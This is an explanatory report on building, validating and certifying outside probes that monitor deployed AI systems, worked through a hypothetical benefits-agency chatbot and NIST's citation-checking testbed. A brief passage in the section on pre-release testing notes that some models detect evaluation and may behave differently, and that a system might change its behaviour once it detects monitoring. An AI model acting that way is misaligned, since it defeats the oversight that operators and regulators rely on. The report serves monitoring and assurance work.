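# External measurement probes for deployed AI systems: building them, validating them and certifying their providers

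## What external measurement probes are and who takes part

An external measurement probe is an automated instrument that takes a defined measurement of an AI system while people are using it. It comes from an organisation that neither made nor runs the system. For example, a probe might report the share of a chatbot's answers that misstate their sources, or count how often an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) went beyond its instructions.

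A hypothetical benefits agency runs an AI assistant that answers 100,000 questions a month from claimants, citing official documents. Some of the answers are wrong, and it is surprisingly hard for anyone to know how many.

The agency has the conversation logs and knows the rules, so in principle it can find out. But checking a single month's answers at two minutes each would take caseworkers more than 3,300 hours, the full-time work of about twenty people. Complaints help little, because a claimant who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. The vendor, which in this example also makes the underlying language model, knows how the model did in its own tests but may never see the agency's traffic. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index for the point that developers often do not know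 how customers use their models unless a customer monitors that use and passes the information back. An outsider such as an ombudsman can type questions into the public page and check the replies, but sees none of the real conversations.

The agency and the vendor also have reasons to prefer a low number. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe the trade-off: insiders who audit their own system may have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may lack the data they need. A probe is an attempt to give an outsider an insider's view. The instrument sits where the traffic is, and a separate organisation answers for what it reports. (Kim and colleagues count as third party anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. On that wording another department of the same firm might qualify, which is too weak for a probe.)

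The name comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes automated tools that check an agent's citations against trusted documents. NIST's definition doesn't require the tools to be independent, so a company could run one on its own product.

Machine-learning researchers also use "probe" to mean an activation probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal numerical states, for instance to predict whether the model is handling a harmful request. An activation probe requires access to the model's internals, and so usually the developer's cooperation. A measurement probe can contain an activation probe, but many measurement probes need only the model's input and output text. From here on, "probe" alone means a measurement probe.

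A bring-your-own probe is one that the operator, a customer or a regulator supplies in place of those built into the system or its monitoring product. A probe layer is a shared connection through which probes from different suppliers read the same system. It would let the ombudsman's probe and an insurer's probe both read the benefits assistant without the agency's engineers building a new connection for each.

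### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers now commonly test AI systems before release. The testers choose the questions, so they can know the right answers. But Rao and colleagues report from the literature that once a system is live, trusted answers are often late, expensive or unavailable.

Claimants write differently from testers. They misspell the names of benefits, combine three questions into one and, in the week after a rule change, all ask about something the test did not cover. AI models are also typically non-deterministic, so the same question can get subtly or even vastly different answers on different days. A pass on one test question therefore reflects only one of a range of possible replies.

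A test result holds for the version tested, but the system changes when the vendor ships a new version of the model or the agency replaces last year's guidance with this year's. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the web page of a Singaporean scheme for firms that test AI, warns buyers that an assessment covers the system as it was at the time of evaluation, not later changes and updates.

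Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. A probe that quietly copies normal traffic is harder for a model to detect, though Rao and colleagues also cite the concern that a system could change its behaviour once it detects monitoring.

The earlier test is still necessary, because a probe that cannot withhold an answer detects a mistake only after the claimant has read the answer.

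### The path of one reading

There are four roles. The developer (here, the vendor) makes the AI model. The operator (the agency) runs the system for its users. The probe provider is the outside organisation that supplies the probe and is responsible for its readings. The relying party (the ombudsman) acts on those readings; in other cases it might be a regulator, a customer or an insurer. One organisation can hold two of these roles. The agency, for example, will probably want to act on the readings too. Claimants hold none of the roles, although their questions pass through the probe.

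Suppose a claimant writes that she has started a twelve-hour-a-week job and asks whether her housing allowance will stop. The assistant searches the agency's documents and replies that the allowance will continue, with a link to a paragraph of guidance. Software copies the question, the reply and the cited paragraph to the probe at the attachment point, which is the place in the system where the probe takes its readings.

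The probe contains an LLM judge, a large language model that scores another system's output against a written rubric. Under this rubric, the judge checks only whether the paragraph supports the sentence that cites it. The paragraph applies only to people above pension age, so it does not support the sentence, and the judge returns the verdict "unsupported" with a line of reasons. The probe stores the verdict and the reasons, along with the time and the version numbers of the assistant and the probe.

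Suppose that at the end of the month the provider has 100,000 such records, and 6,000 carry the verdict "unsupported". The true error rate may not be 6%, because the judge is also a language model and makes its own mistakes.

To find out how many, the provider needs a reference set, a collection of cases with trusted labels. It might be 1,000 old answers that experienced caseworkers have marked, 200 as faulty and 800 as acceptable. If the probe flags 180 of the 200 faulty answers, its sensitivity (the share of true failures it flags) is 90%. If it does not flag 760 of the 800 acceptable answers, its specificity (the share of acceptable cases it leaves unflagged) is 95%.

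Because nearly all of the assistant's real answers are acceptable, most flags can be false alarms even when only one in twenty acceptable answers is wrongly flagged. If the same rates hold on live traffic, about 4,900 of the month's 6,000 flags are false alarms.

So the ombudsman should receive a corrected figure with a margin of uncertainty. This does not seem to be standard practice. One participant in a NIST workshop called the recording of uncertainty in monitoring "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Another said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly, a question that both the relying party and the provider need to answer.

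Even a corrected figure reflects only the criteria in the rubric. If the agency leaves an outdated leaflet among its documents and the assistant quotes it faithfully, the answer passes the probe but still misinforms the claimant.

### Certification and accreditation

The ombudsman cannot easily check the judge, the rubric or the reference set herself, so she has to take the provider's word or somebody else's. Certification is a third party's statement that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent to do its work.

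In the UK, for example, the national accreditation body, UKAS, accredits certification bodies, which then certify that a company's AI management system (its internal policies and controls for AI) meets the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies. BSI, the British standards body, presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. These checks concern how companies manage AI and don't establish whether any particular measurement instrument is accurate.

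People use "certification" and "accreditation" loosely. Singapore's programme "accredits" firms that test AI applications directly. In US healthcare, the *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook v.1* (Hill, 2025) refers to certified laboratories and their scope of accreditation in the same sentence. Checking what an organisation examined is safer than relying on the term it uses.

### What practitioners told NIST

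NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues that NIST published in March 2026, is the fullest account of how practitioners see outside monitoring tools. The team, mainly from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started from 23 papers and drafted a list of monitoring categories, using three language models to help sort the abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three virtual workshops: one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 invited experts from academia, civil society and industry, and one for the NIST AI Consortium with 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, but the methods appendix gives a total of over 250. The literature review grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme into six categories of monitoring and a longer list of gaps, barriers and open questions.

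Nobody recorded the sessions, so the anonymous quotations come from notes and are near-verbatim. The report is good evidence of what informed people thought was missing in the spring of 2025, but weaker evidence of how widely they shared any one complaint. The team did not test any tools.

Workshop participants described a lack of standards for monitoring after deployment, a problem that several papers in the review also raise. Participants also did not know where to find monitoring tools that someone had already vetted. One asked whether third-party or commercial tools were available at all, and added, "Has anyone assessed them?" Rao and colleagues cite no such assessment in reply. An assessment may still have existed, but the person asking was among specialists and apparently did not know of one.

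Another participant, discussing security monitoring, called for standardisation across providers through an "abstraction layer", which in software is a common interface that hides the differences between the systems behind it. A probe layer would be close to this. This was one person's remark, and other statements in the report suggest such standardisation would be difficult. For example, a participant complained that every use case has its own logic for producing metrics, which prevents people from building common monitoring platforms.

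Both can be right. A rubric about housing allowances is useless to a hospital, but the hospital and the agency could still send copies of their traffic to their probes in the same format. They could share the connection and the record-keeping, while the measurement would remain specific to each.

Participants also observed that third-party evaluations are often one-off, and asked how to build lasting infrastructure for continuous evaluation from outside the organisation. External probes are meant to provide more or less that kind of infrastructure.

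### What is in use, on trial and proposed

Operators can already install monitoring tools. Rao and colleagues describe a quickly expanding supply, from commercial products such as Datadog and Arize AI to open-source ones such as LangTrace. But the readings from these tools typically go to the operator, so they don't help the ombudsman.

NIST calls its work on probes early research and tests them on an open-source pipeline that writes cited reports. It says new probes can be added without overhauling the infrastructure, because each probe has its own rubric. This is a small-scale version of bring-your-own probes, within one research system.

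Outside testing by people has gone further. In Singapore, a pilot between March and May 2025 paired organisations deploying generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. More than 30 organisations took part, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Kim and colleagues tried a prototype assurance process, built on interviews and a scoring matrix, on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Both efforts rely on assessors who examine a system for a limited time.

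Two assurance schemes appeared on 14 October 2026. One is BSI's performance assessment for finished applications built on language models, which can measure answer correctness and factual consistency, among other things, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The benefits agency could buy this assessment to get an independent evaluation of its assistant, but the assessment would not cover the firm whose probe monitors the assistant afterwards.

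Singapore's accreditation programme comes closer, because it assesses the outside firm. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan as the first five accredited firms. Assessors look at a firm's technical competence, operations and finances, and accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific testing competencies. But the AI Verify Foundation limits entry to companies that offer testing as a service, "not just testing product", so a supplier that offers only an automated instrument would seem to be ineligible.

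The nearest thing to a certified probe provider is in American healthcare, where the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry body, certifies suppliers of what it calls assurance resources. One of them, according to CHAI's *Citadel AI* page, is a company that sells automated testing and monitoring software for AI systems in healthcare. CHAI's January 2026 slides also list monitoring among the functions of the governance platforms it certifies. But a hospital cannot tell from the certification alone whether anyone ran the firm's monitor on cases with known answers and counted its mistakes. Fierce Healthcare reported in February 2026 that CHAI's wider oversight ambitions had faltered and that its AI labs had been scrapped.

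As of mid-October 2026, no scheme appears to test the live readings of an AI probe and certify its provider on the results, with the possible exception of CHAI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, considers the related question of how to assure the quality of firms that check other people's AI. A follow-up body, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, started in June 2026 in partnership with BCS, the professional body for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). Work on certifying probe providers is less advanced, and appears in the NIST report only as a request from one anonymous participant.

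## Deciding what to measure and writing the probe

The ombudsman worries that the assistant misinforms claimants. "Misinforms" is too vague to measure, because an answer can misinform by contradicting the rules, or by being correct but leaving out what the claimant needed to know. Somebody has to choose a meaning and define it precisely enough that two people counting separately would reach about the same number.

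Practitioners often struggle with this step. One participant in the NIST workshops said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," and Rao and colleagues found the same complaint in the research literature.

### Defining the quantity

A usable definition specifies the unit, the event that counts as a failure, the population, the period and the decision the figure will inform. For the benefits assistant, the quantity is the monthly share of cited answers in which the cited passage does not support the claim.

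The unit here is one answer, because a claimant acts on the whole answer. The choice of unit changes the result. After correction for the judge's mistakes, the example month has about 1,200 faulty answers out of 100,000. If every answer has three citations and each faulty answer contains exactly one bad citation, then 1.2% of answers are faulty but only 0.4% of citations are (1,200 of 300,000). Both figures are accurate, so the vendor could advertise the lower one while the ombudsman complained about the higher one.

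The event being measured is a cited passage that fails to support the claim attached to it, and one such passage makes the whole answer faulty. A wrong answer can still pass, as with the outdated leaflet, and a correct statement that links to the wrong paragraph fails even though it misleads nobody. The agency accepts this mismatch because a judge can check support against a document, but checking whether the answer is right for a particular claimant requires a caseworker.

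Some researchers think support is too narrow a test. *CiteEval* (2025), a framework for evaluating citations, adds criteria based on what people consider a good citation and includes a benchmark of human ratings for each statement. Broader criteria would probably capture more of what matters to claimants, but they would also give judges more room to disagree, making the number harder for an ombudsman to defend in public.

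The population is answers to real claimants that contain at least one citation, so it leaves out test questions typed by agency staff. It also leaves out answers with no citation, so the reported rate of faulty answers can fall without claimants being any better informed. Suppose a new version of the assistant stops citing anything on the 10,000 hardest questions, which used to produce half of the faulty answers. The reported rate falls from 1.2% to 0.7% (600 of 90,000). The provider should therefore publish the share of uncited answers next to the main figure. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes a similar pair of measures for AI research agents: the fraction of claims that a reader can trace to a source, and whether the citations support the claims.

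The period is a calendar month, which suits a monthly report but can hide a bad week. If 3.3% of answers are faulty in the week after a rule change and 0.5% in the other three weeks, the month still averages 1.2%.

The decision is the easiest part to forget. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats it as the whole point of evaluation, which should link measurable conditions to concrete steps such as rolling back a system or escalating a problem. Suppose the agency promises the ombudsman that it will return to the previous version of the assistant if the corrected figure passes 3%. A measurement accurate to within half a percentage point is precise enough for that decision, but not for choosing between two versions that differ by 0.2 points.

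Participants in the NIST workshops also asked for baselines. The agency's telephone advisers presumably misstate the guidance sometimes too. If they do so in 2% of calls, the assistant's 1.2% looks good, but only if someone has measured the calls the same way.

Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people are under pressure to improve it. The vendor could get a nearly perfect score by making the assistant paste whole paragraphs of official guidance into every reply. The guidance would support every statement in the reply, but most claimants would give up reading.

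### Six categories of monitoring

The share of unsupported answers covers only one aspect of the assistant. The table gives one possible quantity to measure in the assistant for each of Rao and colleagues' six categories.

| Category | What NIST means by it | A quantity for the benefits assistant | Can an outsider measure it from conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of cited answers in a month whose cited passage does not support the claim | Yes, with the text of the cited passages |
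| Operations | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Share of questions that get no reply within ten seconds | No, it needs server logs |
| Human factors | Whether the system is clear to people and its output is good | Share of conversations in which the claimant has to ask the same question again | Partly; finding out whether she understood takes a survey |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Share of attempts to extract another claimant's details that succeed | Partly; it also needs logs of the records the assistant opened |
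| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Share of conversations in which the assistant says it is automated before it gives advice | Yes, once someone has chosen the rule |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether wide downstream effects are good for people | Change in the share of eligible people who claim the allowance, against similar areas without the assistant | No, it needs claims and population data |

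An outside probe that reads conversations is well suited to measuring functionality and compliance. According to Rao and colleagues, practitioners mostly know what they want from functionality monitoring but disagree about methods, while in compliance they are less sure what to look for.

Measuring operations requires system logs, because a request that crashes on arrival never becomes a conversation. The agency's engineers usually have these logs, though workshop participants complained that logs are hard to assemble when a system runs across many machines. The security figure covers only the attack attempts that the probe recognises, so an attack that succeeds unnoticed is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

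Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the published papers. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected the topic.

The categories overlap, as NIST acknowledges. An answer that misstates the deadline for an appeal could be both a functionality failure and a compliance failure. The overlap does little harm as long as nobody adds together the figures for the six categories.

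### Effects on users' wellbeing

Suppose the agency wants to know whether the assistant makes claimants more anxious about money. This could fall under human factors or large-scale impacts. It is much harder to measure than citations because the outcome lies outside the conversation. A claimant who stops typing may be reassured or may have given up, and the log looks the same in both cases.

The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, explains in an essay why AI's psychological and social effects are hard to measure. Emotional dependency or a loss of critical thinking happens in a person, so measuring it directly means following people's feelings, behaviour and use of AI over time, which is slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore tend to measure the AI's behaviour, such as how sycophantic it is (how readily it agrees with the user), and treat that as a sign of risk. The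 Center accepts that the link is real but calls it indirect. The essay argues for a new research field and contains no trial data.

Participants in the NIST workshops called this temptation the streetlight effect, after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Rao and colleagues also cite Tamkin and colleagues, who wrote about Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing chatbot use, and cautioned that chat data does not show the full effects of AI on society or settle what a user intended.

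A probe on live traffic avoids some of the problems described in the Center's essay. Many benchmarks score a single reply to a single prompt, although harm may build up over dozens or hundreds of exchanges. Longer tests need a fixed script or a second AI to play the human, and neither behaves much like a real person. Testers also tend to send prompts directly to the model, without the instructions and screen design of the finished product. A probe covers real people using the finished product for as long as they use it, though its only information about them is what they type.

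To measure wellbeing itself, the agency would need to build a study around the probe. It could recruit willing new claimants, give a randomly chosen half of them access to the assistant and the other half access to the telephone line, and ask everyone to fill in the same short questionnaire at the start and after three months. If the assistant shifted scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, the study would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this small effect, and more to allow for dropouts.

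Random assignment is important because someone who asks about eviction at two in the morning is already in distress. In a simple comparison of heavy and light users, the assistant would appear to cause the troubles that drove people to use it. A pop-up survey in the chat window would be cheaper, but one workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore automated surveys unless they are unhappy.

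In such a study, the probe would record what the assistant did, such as how often it ignored a claimant's mention of distress. The provider could also publish that figure without a study, and it might be well worth knowing, but the provider shouldn't call it a wellbeing score.

### Inside NIST's research testbed

Citations are a far easier target, and NIST chose them for its testbed, the open-source pipeline that writes cited reports. NIST's *Demo Codebase for agentic-research-measurement-probes*, the catalogue record for the code, gives March 2026 as the date of the first release. A run goes like this:

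1. The user supplies a research question and a fixed collection of documents that people have selected in advance.
2. The program splits the documents into chunks and assesses every chunk for relevance to the question.
3. A language model writes the report section by section, with a numbered citation after each claim it takes from the documents.
4. When a section is finished, three probes run automatically on every citation in it.
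5. In each probe, an LLM judge compares the claim with the source passage under a strict rubric. It returns a structured verdict, with a rationale that explains how the passage supports the claim or fails to.
6. The program stores the verdicts in a machine-readable audit trail beside the report.

NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, a set of slides from an April 2026 webinar, includes a sample report on in-memory computing. The model gpt-oss-120b wrote the report from a single computer science textbook. According to one sentence in the report, keeping data in main memory can cut query time from seconds or minutes to milliseconds. The judge has to decide whether the textbook passage supports that sentence.

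NIST deliberately fixed the document collection. The documents define the full set of correct answers, and the team can rule out open-ended search as a source of error. In *A New NIST ITL Project Can Help Build Trust in Federal AI*, a technology company's blog post about the webinar, Buccigrossi calls this an "absolute ground truth", meaning that any claim the text doesn't explicitly support is an error. This is fine as a scoring rule, although it counts a true statement as an error if the statement is missing from the textbook.

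The benefits agency could not copy all of this arrangement. Assessing every chunk for every question is practical when the product is one long report, but with 5,000 chunks of guidance and 100,000 questions a month, it would take 500 million relevance checks a month. The agency's assistant therefore searches the guidance, and sometimes it finds the wrong paragraph. A probe that receives only the cited paragraph cannot detect that a better one existed. The guidance also changes, so each record has to include the paragraph as it stood when the claimant asked.

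The audit trail is probably the most useful part for an outsider. *From Fluent to Verifiable* proposes that such records should let an independent reviewer check a claim with far less effort than it took to produce, using only the output, a record of where each claim came from, and the sources. Its counterexample is the AI Scientist, an automated research system whose evaluators spent hours tracing code and logs to find out what it had really optimised. With NIST's kind of record, a caseworker who doubts a verdict can open one entry and read a one-paragraph rationale. The rationale shows her where to look, but it was written by the judge that gave the verdict, so it is not independent evidence that the verdict is right.

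NIST does not appear to have published any accuracy figures for these probes, as its slides, project page and code record contain none. The slides list evaluating improvements in accuracy and grounding as future work, and the project page describes "fully characterized measurements" as a long-run possibility. The testbed shows how to build a citation probe, but not how often the judge is wrong. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) study that question for judges of this general kind in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*

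### Three probes on one answer

NIST's three demonstration probes look for different faults in a citation.

The faithfulness probe checks that the source states or clearly implies the claim and does not contradict it. The completeness probe checks that the claim keeps the source's meaning, important trade-offs and level of certainty, for example by not changing "suggests" to "proves". The sufficiency probe checks that the source is strong enough to support the claim, and that the claim does not present a local finding as a general one.

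Take the claimant who is about to start a twelve-hour-a-week job, and suppose that this time the assistant finds the right paragraph of guidance:

> A claimant who starts work of fewer than 16 hours a week keeps the housing allowance for 13 weeks. The agency then reviews the award and may reduce it. The claimant must report the new job within 14 days. In March, the Northfield office completed most reviews within two weeks.

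The assistant replies: "Your housing allowance will continue when you start your new job. You have 30 days to report the job. The agency completes reviews within two weeks." All three sentences cite the paragraph.

The sentence about reporting the job fails on faithfulness, because the paragraph gives 14 days and not 30.

The sentence saying that the allowance continues passes on faithfulness, because twelve hours is under the limit and the paragraph says the claimant keeps the allowance. It fails on completeness, because it leaves out the 13-week limit and the possible cut. This could be the most expensive fault for the claimant if she relies on the sentence when signing a lease.

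The sentence about reviews fails on sufficiency. It turns one office's experience in one month into a promise about the whole agency.

The faults that the three evaluators catch can overlap, although NIST's code record describes the evaluators as "mutually exclusive". The sentence about reviews also drops the word "most", which the completeness probe should flag, and a strict judge might mark the whole sentence as unsupported by the paragraph. That one sentence could then fail all three probes. A provider that adds up the failures will overstate the problem, so it should report each probe separately or give the share of answers that fail at least one.

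Only the faithfulness probe matches the quantity the ombudsman chose. By that measure, the reply is faulty because of the 30 days. If the assistant had got the deadline right and said nothing about how long reviews take, the reply would have passed even though it left out the possible cut. The agency might therefore want to publish completeness as a second figure. Running all three probes costs more, because 100,000 answers with three citations each need 900,000 judgements a month.

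The provider must also decide how to turn verdicts into a count. Buccigrossi reports that NIST's probes give scores between 0 and 1. If the provider's judge does the same, the provider needs a cut-off that determines whether a score of 0.6, for example, counts as supported. Changing that cut-off will change the monthly figure even if the assistant hasn't changed.

### What a bring-your-own probe must declare

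NIST built both the testbed and the probes, so they fit together, but a bring-your-own probe has to run in a system its supplier did not build. The operator needs to know in advance what the probe requires and what it will do when something goes wrong. The relying party needs to know what the readings can be used for.

Monitoring products already have something close to this, called custom evaluators. Microsoft's *Custom evaluators (preview)* describes those in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and Datadog's *Evaluation Developer Guide* describes those in its monitoring product. In both products, customers can write a check as ordinary code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Microsoft runs its evaluators in batches and advises against relying on the preview for production work. Datadog's can run on live responses.

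The table lists seven things a probe should declare, with an example for the benefits assistant and the closest equivalent in each product.

| Declaration | Probe for the benefits assistant | Microsoft | Datadog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Question, answer and every cited paragraph as it stood at the time | A declared list of required fields | Standard slots for input, output, expected output, metadata and identifiers |
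| Output format | "Supported", "unsupported" or "not measured", with a reason | Code gives a number from 0 to 1; a judge gives a result and a reason | A value, with optional reasoning, pass or fail, metadata and tags |
| Version | One number that covers the rubric, the judge model and the software | Stored versions of each evaluator | No dedicated field, though metadata or tags could hold it |
| Sampling rule | Every cited answer | Depends on the data submitted for the run | Depends on when the operator's code calls the evaluator |
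| Time limit | 60 seconds per answer | Two minutes per call for code | None in the guide |
| Behaviour on failure | Returns "not measured", counted separately | For code, a score of 0.0 marked as an error | No general rule for evaluators in production |
| Intended use | A monthly rate for the agency and the ombudsman; no decisions about single claims | A free-text description | No dedicated field |

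**Inputs.** A judge can check an answer only against what it receives. In one of Datadog's sample prompts, the judge must decide whether a response is factually accurate but receives only the response. It then has to rely on what its model learned in training, which doesn't help with an allowance rule that changed last month. Another sample, for live use, runs an evaluator that compares the output with an expected output, but leaves the expected output empty. These are teaching examples, but a customer could easily copy the mistake. A probe should list its required inputs and return no reading if any are missing.

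DeepEval's *Citation Faithfulness* metric, from an open-source evaluation toolkit, is stricter about this. It requires the question, the answer and the retrieved passages, and checks whether each numbered citation points to a passage that supports its claim. Microsoft's code evaluators run without network access, so a probe written for them could not look up the agency's guidance and would have to receive it with the answer.

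The inputs also depend on the unit. Microsoft can pass an evaluator a whole conversation instead of a single exchange. Its sample compliance check scores a conversation 1 if the assistant used the phrase "not financial advice" and 0 if it didn't. Code like this is cheap to run and gives the same result every time, but it would fail an assistant that said "this isn't financial advice". An LLM judge would handle the rewording but would make other mistakes. The benefits probe could use code to confirm that the cited paragraph exists and an LLM judge to decide whether it supports the claim.

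**Output format.** If every supplier invents its own output format, the agency has to write a new translation for each probe. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports on its own operation, has defined shared fields for an evaluation's name, its score label and a written explanation. It has since moved these fields to a separate set of conventions for generative AI. A common format like this makes it easy to store two suppliers' readings together, but it doesn't make them comparable, because two probes can both report "faithfulness" and use different rubrics.

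The version number has to cover everything that could change a verdict, including the judge's underlying model. In Datadog, a developer can publish a judge from code as a draft, which someone then activates in the product. Publishing again can update the existing draft, so a provider that wants to explain a past figure should keep its own dated copies of the judge.

**Sampling rule.** LLM judges are expensive, so operators often want to check only some of the traffic. Fiddler, another monitoring company, lets customers set a sampling rate for each evaluation rule. At a rate of 0.1, the product evaluates about a tenth of the matching traces (a trace is the full record of one task). It keeps or skips each trace as a whole, so it never scores only part of a multi-step task. Fiddler suggests that a representative sample usually preserves the quality signal, and mentions samples of 5% to 20%.

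Whether a 5% sample is enough depends on the decision. For the benefits assistant, 5% is 5,000 answers a month, and sampling alone leaves the corrected figure of 1.2% uncertain by about 0.8 points either way. The agency could still tell that the figure was below its 3% limit, but it could easily miss a rise from 1.2% to 1.8%. The declaration should also specify who draws the sample, because an operator that chooses which answers are measured can choose the easy ones.

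**Time limit and behaviour on failure.** The time limit and the handling of failed judgements can change the published number. Suppose 2,000 of the month's 100,000 judgements time out, and the judge flags 6% of the other 98,000, or 5,880 answers. If the provider leaves the time-outs out of the calculation, the corrected rate is still about 1.2%. If it counts them as passes, the rate falls to about 1.0%. If it counts them as failures, the rate rises to about 3.4%, and the agency withdraws its assistant even though a slow server caused the increase.

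By default, Microsoft's code evaluators record an exception or time-out as 0.0, which counts it as a failure. They also mark the result as an error, so a careful analyst can remove it later. But Microsoft then advises developers to catch errors themselves and return a fallback score, which keeps a batch running but makes a failed measurement look like a real one.

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of LLMs as outside observers of other systems, had to abandon two measurement windows because software checks let unrecognised input through by default. It recommends that a check refuse anything it cannot parse. A probe that only reads copies of the traffic cannot refuse input, so the equivalent is to return "not measured" and publish the number of such cases. That number matters because the answers that time out are unlikely to be a random sample. Long answers with many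 citations take longest to judge, and they may well contain more errors.

Neither product has a dedicated field for a probe's intended use, although Microsoft's free-text description could hold it. The example probe's many false alarms are tolerable when estimating a monthly rate, because the provider can correct for them. But if the agency used the same flags to withdraw answers automatically, about four out of five withdrawals would be mistakes.

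## Choosing where the probe attaches

For each reading, the benefits probe needs the question, the answer and every cited paragraph as it stood when the claimant asked. Whether it gets all three depends on where it attaches. The six main candidates range from the public web page on the outside to the chips in a data centre. A probe further in usually gets more detail, but it needs more cooperation from the agency or the vendor, which gives them more opportunities to change the data before it reaches the probe.

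### Test questions through the public interface

The ombudsman could attach a probe to the public page tomorrow, without asking anyone. Her software would type in questions, save the replies and follow the links to the guidance. It would handle no claimant's data and would not delay anyone's reply.

The drawbacks are that she sees no real conversations and needs a lot of questions. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the share of faulty answers from 1.2% to 1.8%, she would need to ask about 6,400 questions before the rise and 6,400 after it, even if she marked every reply perfectly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators who can test only the commercial product may run into rate limits before they have enough data. Nobody handles the replies between the page and her software,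 but the agency could still recognise her questions by the internet address they came from and send them to a better model.

Outside testing is much better at showing that something has changed. A model served through an API (the interface through which other software calls it) may change even though vendors typically offer "version-pinned" access, which suggests that it will stay the same. The vendor may replace the hardware or software that runs the model, or adjust the model itself to block a new kind of attack (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025).

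A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every candidate. The detection method in that paper uses the logarithms of these probabilities. They fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method uses simple statistics to separate a real shift from the fluctuation. It could detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, which is one small update to the model's weights. But only some APIs return these values, and a public chat page normally doesn't.

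*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the text of a model's replies. It searches for "border inputs", prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, so even a tiny change to the model can change which one it produces. Later it sends the same prompts again and compares the two sets of replies. On TinyChange, a benchmark of small, deliberate changes to models, B3IT did about as well as methods that use more than the text, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

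A textbook calculation with an invented prompt shows why border inputs save so many queries. Suppose the model continued the prompt with "yes" half the time before an update and 80% of the time after it. About 40 queries before the update and 40 after it give an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. That risk applies to every comparison, so a daily check would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Cutting the risk to one in a thousand reduces this to roughly one every three years, but takes about 85 queries before the update and 85 after it.

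An alarm doesn't identify what changed. The benefits assistant puts passages of guidance into its prompts, so a new leaflet could set off the alarm as easily as a new model. If the agency ran the check directly on the vendor's API, changes to the guidance wouldn't affect the result. Either way, somebody still has to find out whether the answers got better or worse.

### A gateway that sees requests and responses

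A gateway is software that every request and response passes through. The agency could put one in front of the whole assistant, where it would record what the claimant typed and read, but only a link to the guidance. The agency could instead put it between the assistant and the vendor's model, where it would record the full prompt, including the paragraphs the assistant found, but miss anything the assistant does to the reply afterwards, such as removing a broken link.

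Either gateway can hold a reply back until a check has finished. Vendors already offer such checks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for governing AI during use, found output filters at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS sells a layer that customers configure, while OpenAI has a free service that customers can call before or after the model replies. These filters look for content such as hate speech. Comparing an answer with its sources is slower, and the benefits probe has a limit of 60 seconds. Few claimants would wait a minute for every reply, so here the gateway should send the probe a copy and let the reply through, which adds almost no delay.

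Whoever runs the gateway can drop or edit records, and the agency's engineers can route some of the traffic around it. The vendor's bill can help reveal missing records, but not edited ones, because all four companies in Ansari's taxonomy count the tokens in each request. If the bill shows 100,000 model calls and the probe received 94,000 records, the other 6,000 need an explanation. One question can trigger several calls, so the provider would need to know the usual ratio.

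The main drawback of attaching the probe at a gateway is the loss of privacy. Claimants type in names, illnesses and debts, and the gateway receives all of it whether or not the probe needs it. Ansari judges that the law on monitoring individual queries is less developed than the technology.

### Logs and traces

Most large software systems already keep records for their engineers, and a probe can read those instead of the live traffic. A log entry records one event. A trace follows one request through the application (OpenTelemetry, *Traces*) and consists of spans. Each span represents one unit of work and contains a name, timings and other details (OpenTelemetry, *Observability primer*).

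When the claimant asks about her new job, the trace might contain four spans:

1. The whole request, from question to reply (6.2 seconds).
2. The search of the guidance, which returned three paragraphs (0.4 seconds).
3. The call to the vendor's model (5.5 seconds).
4. The formatting of the reply and its links (0.1 seconds).

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI supply common field names for the model the application requested, the model that replied, the number of tokens, the system instructions, the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the documents a search returned.

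A trace can follow the conventions and still omit the paragraph that the judge in a citation probe has to read. Recording the messages is optional, because they are likely to contain personal data, and the software may shorten them. For each document, the conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score.

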